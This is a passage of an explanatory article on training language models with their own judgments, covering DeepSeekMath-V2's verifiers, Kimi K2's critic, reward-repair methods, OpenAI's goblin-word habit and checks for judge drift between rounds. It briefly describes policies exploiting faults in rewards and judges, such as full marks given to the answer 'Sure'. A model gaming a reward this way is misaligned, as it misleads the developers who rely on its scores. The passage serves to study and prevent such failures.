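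In each round, the team trained the verifier first and started the policy from the verifier's weights. The final model both writes and checks proofs. As the policy improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so in the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced the human labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. Each proof received the lowest score for which the meta-verifier confirmed enough critiques. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof counted as correct.

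Repetition helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If a single analysis finds a flaw 20% of the time, 16 independent analyses will find it at least once 97% of the time. If the verifier never recognises a proof's flaw, the proof will enter the training data labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgment well. Proofs labelled correct most need an expert audit, because nothing else would reveal the flaws the verifier missed.

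Experts also graded the finished model's best proofs, which came from an extensive search with up to 64 checks per proof. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results are good outside evidence for the system as a whole, but they do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because the team used its own verifier to grade the proofs.

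### Critics updated on checkable tasks

Kimi K2, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judges its own answers on tasks where no program can check them. Moonshot's Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of such a task. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to judge from open and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some of these criteria express general values, some are meant to stop reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

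Meanwhile, the policy also solves problems with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic. If the critic prefers a fluent wrong solution to a clumsy right one, the known answer reveals the mistake. There is no known answer to correct a critic that prefers stock phrases in a condolence letter. Moonshot expects the skill learned on checkable problems to improve the critic's more subjective judgments. The report's description of the loop includes no comparison with a critic that did not receive the updates, so it is evidence that Moonshot uses the method, but not that judging skill transfers.

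In the earlier result, skill at judging English answers carried over to Korean, which suggests that such transfer is possible. But the answers were open-ended in both languages, so the result gives little evidence about transfer from mathematics to letters.

More direct evidence suggests that rewarding final answers alone does not make a model a reliable judge of reasoning. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested a single model that solves problems and critiques each of its own steps. With rewards only for the final answer and the format, the model caught 31.6% of faulty steps. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised this to 57.3%. GPT-5 mini labelled which steps were faulty, and its labels matched known results about 90% of the time on the subset where they could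 be compared. Using the critiques as an additional reward for solving problems brought no robust gains.

So learning to get answers right did not by itself teach these models to recognise errors, even in the same subject. Transfer to creative writing is presumably harder. A direct test would take two copies of a critic, one updated on checkable problems and one not, and compare how well each agrees with newly collected human preferences between open-ended answers.

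Other designs draw the evidence from the domain where the judge will work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes medical evaluators whose criteria come from patient records and conversations. According to the survey, their rewards still depend on people, because those records and standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic trains alongside an agent, but its instructions require it to base every suggestion on the task's official score.

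*Reward Engine* (2026) keeps the reward frozen while it is in use and updates it only between uses. Before each use, the method tests the reward on counterexamples, and a repaired reward must also pass all the earlier test cases. For example, if a judge once gave full marks to the answer "Sure", that answer can stay in the test set permanently. These tests catch known faults that return, but the policy may still find a new fault while the reward is frozen.

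Major developers have trained models, including DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2, partly on the models' own judgments. In both cases, people supplied the initial labels, and experts or known answers later corrected the judge. Both models date from 2025, so they do not show how common the practice is among the newest models.

### A verbal habit that spread through training data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread through several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. The cause was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers containing either word above answers to the same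 problem without them.

Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. As creature words became more common in training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in training without those instructions. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

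In this account, a reward amplified a harmless habit, and reused outputs passed it on to the next model. Both steps also occur in self-judging training, but the account does not describe the models judging themselves, so this is not a case of self-preference. Neither an answer key nor an ordinary benchmark would have caught the habit. Users and employees noticed it, and a comparison of answers to the same task with and without the words revealed which reward was responsible.

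### Measuring drift between rounds

To detect drift, a training team has to compare successive models on the same prompts and keep some evidence out of training. The most direct measure is how often the judge agrees with new human labels on the current policy's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75% at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 1,100 newly labeled comparisons per round.

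Agreement between the judge and people can fall because the judge has got worse or because the answers have improved and become harder to tell apart. Running the previous judge on the same new pairs shows which. If agreement has dropped from 80% to 75% and the previous judge also gets 75% on the new pairs, the pairs have probably become harder. If the previous judge still gets 80%, the new one has got worse.

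The team also needs to measure the gap between the model's own scores and an outside score. Raw scores are hard to compare, so it helps to convert both to win rates against the starting policy's answers. Suppose the model's own judge prefers the new answers 70% of the time after one round and 85% after two, while people prefer them 65% and 60% of the time. The gap has grown from 5 points to 25, and the answers have become worse since the first round. The outside score must come from people or a judge that training does not use. If the team repeatedly picks models by that score, the score becomes another target and needs replacing.

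Self-judging training can make answers longer or shorter. Self-rewarding made them longer, but in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting led to short answers, and a reward for low entropy led to text that repeated until the length limit. Training on true answers also made solutions longer, so a change in length is a reason to read the answers rather than proof of a fault.

Responses to unrelated prompts can become less diverse in wording as well as in final answers. A program can list the words whose frequency has changed most since the previous round. Such a list could have alerted a reader to "goblin" even if no one had suspected it.

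A team should also run tests outside the area it is training. After training on MATH with the slow teacher, Llama 3.2 3B improved in mathematics, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 57.3% to 49.9%. Training on true answers lowered it further, to 47.5%, so reliable labels in mathematics did not prevent the decline in instruction-following.

These checks have to happen before a round's outputs enter the next training set. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop it from mentioning goblins.
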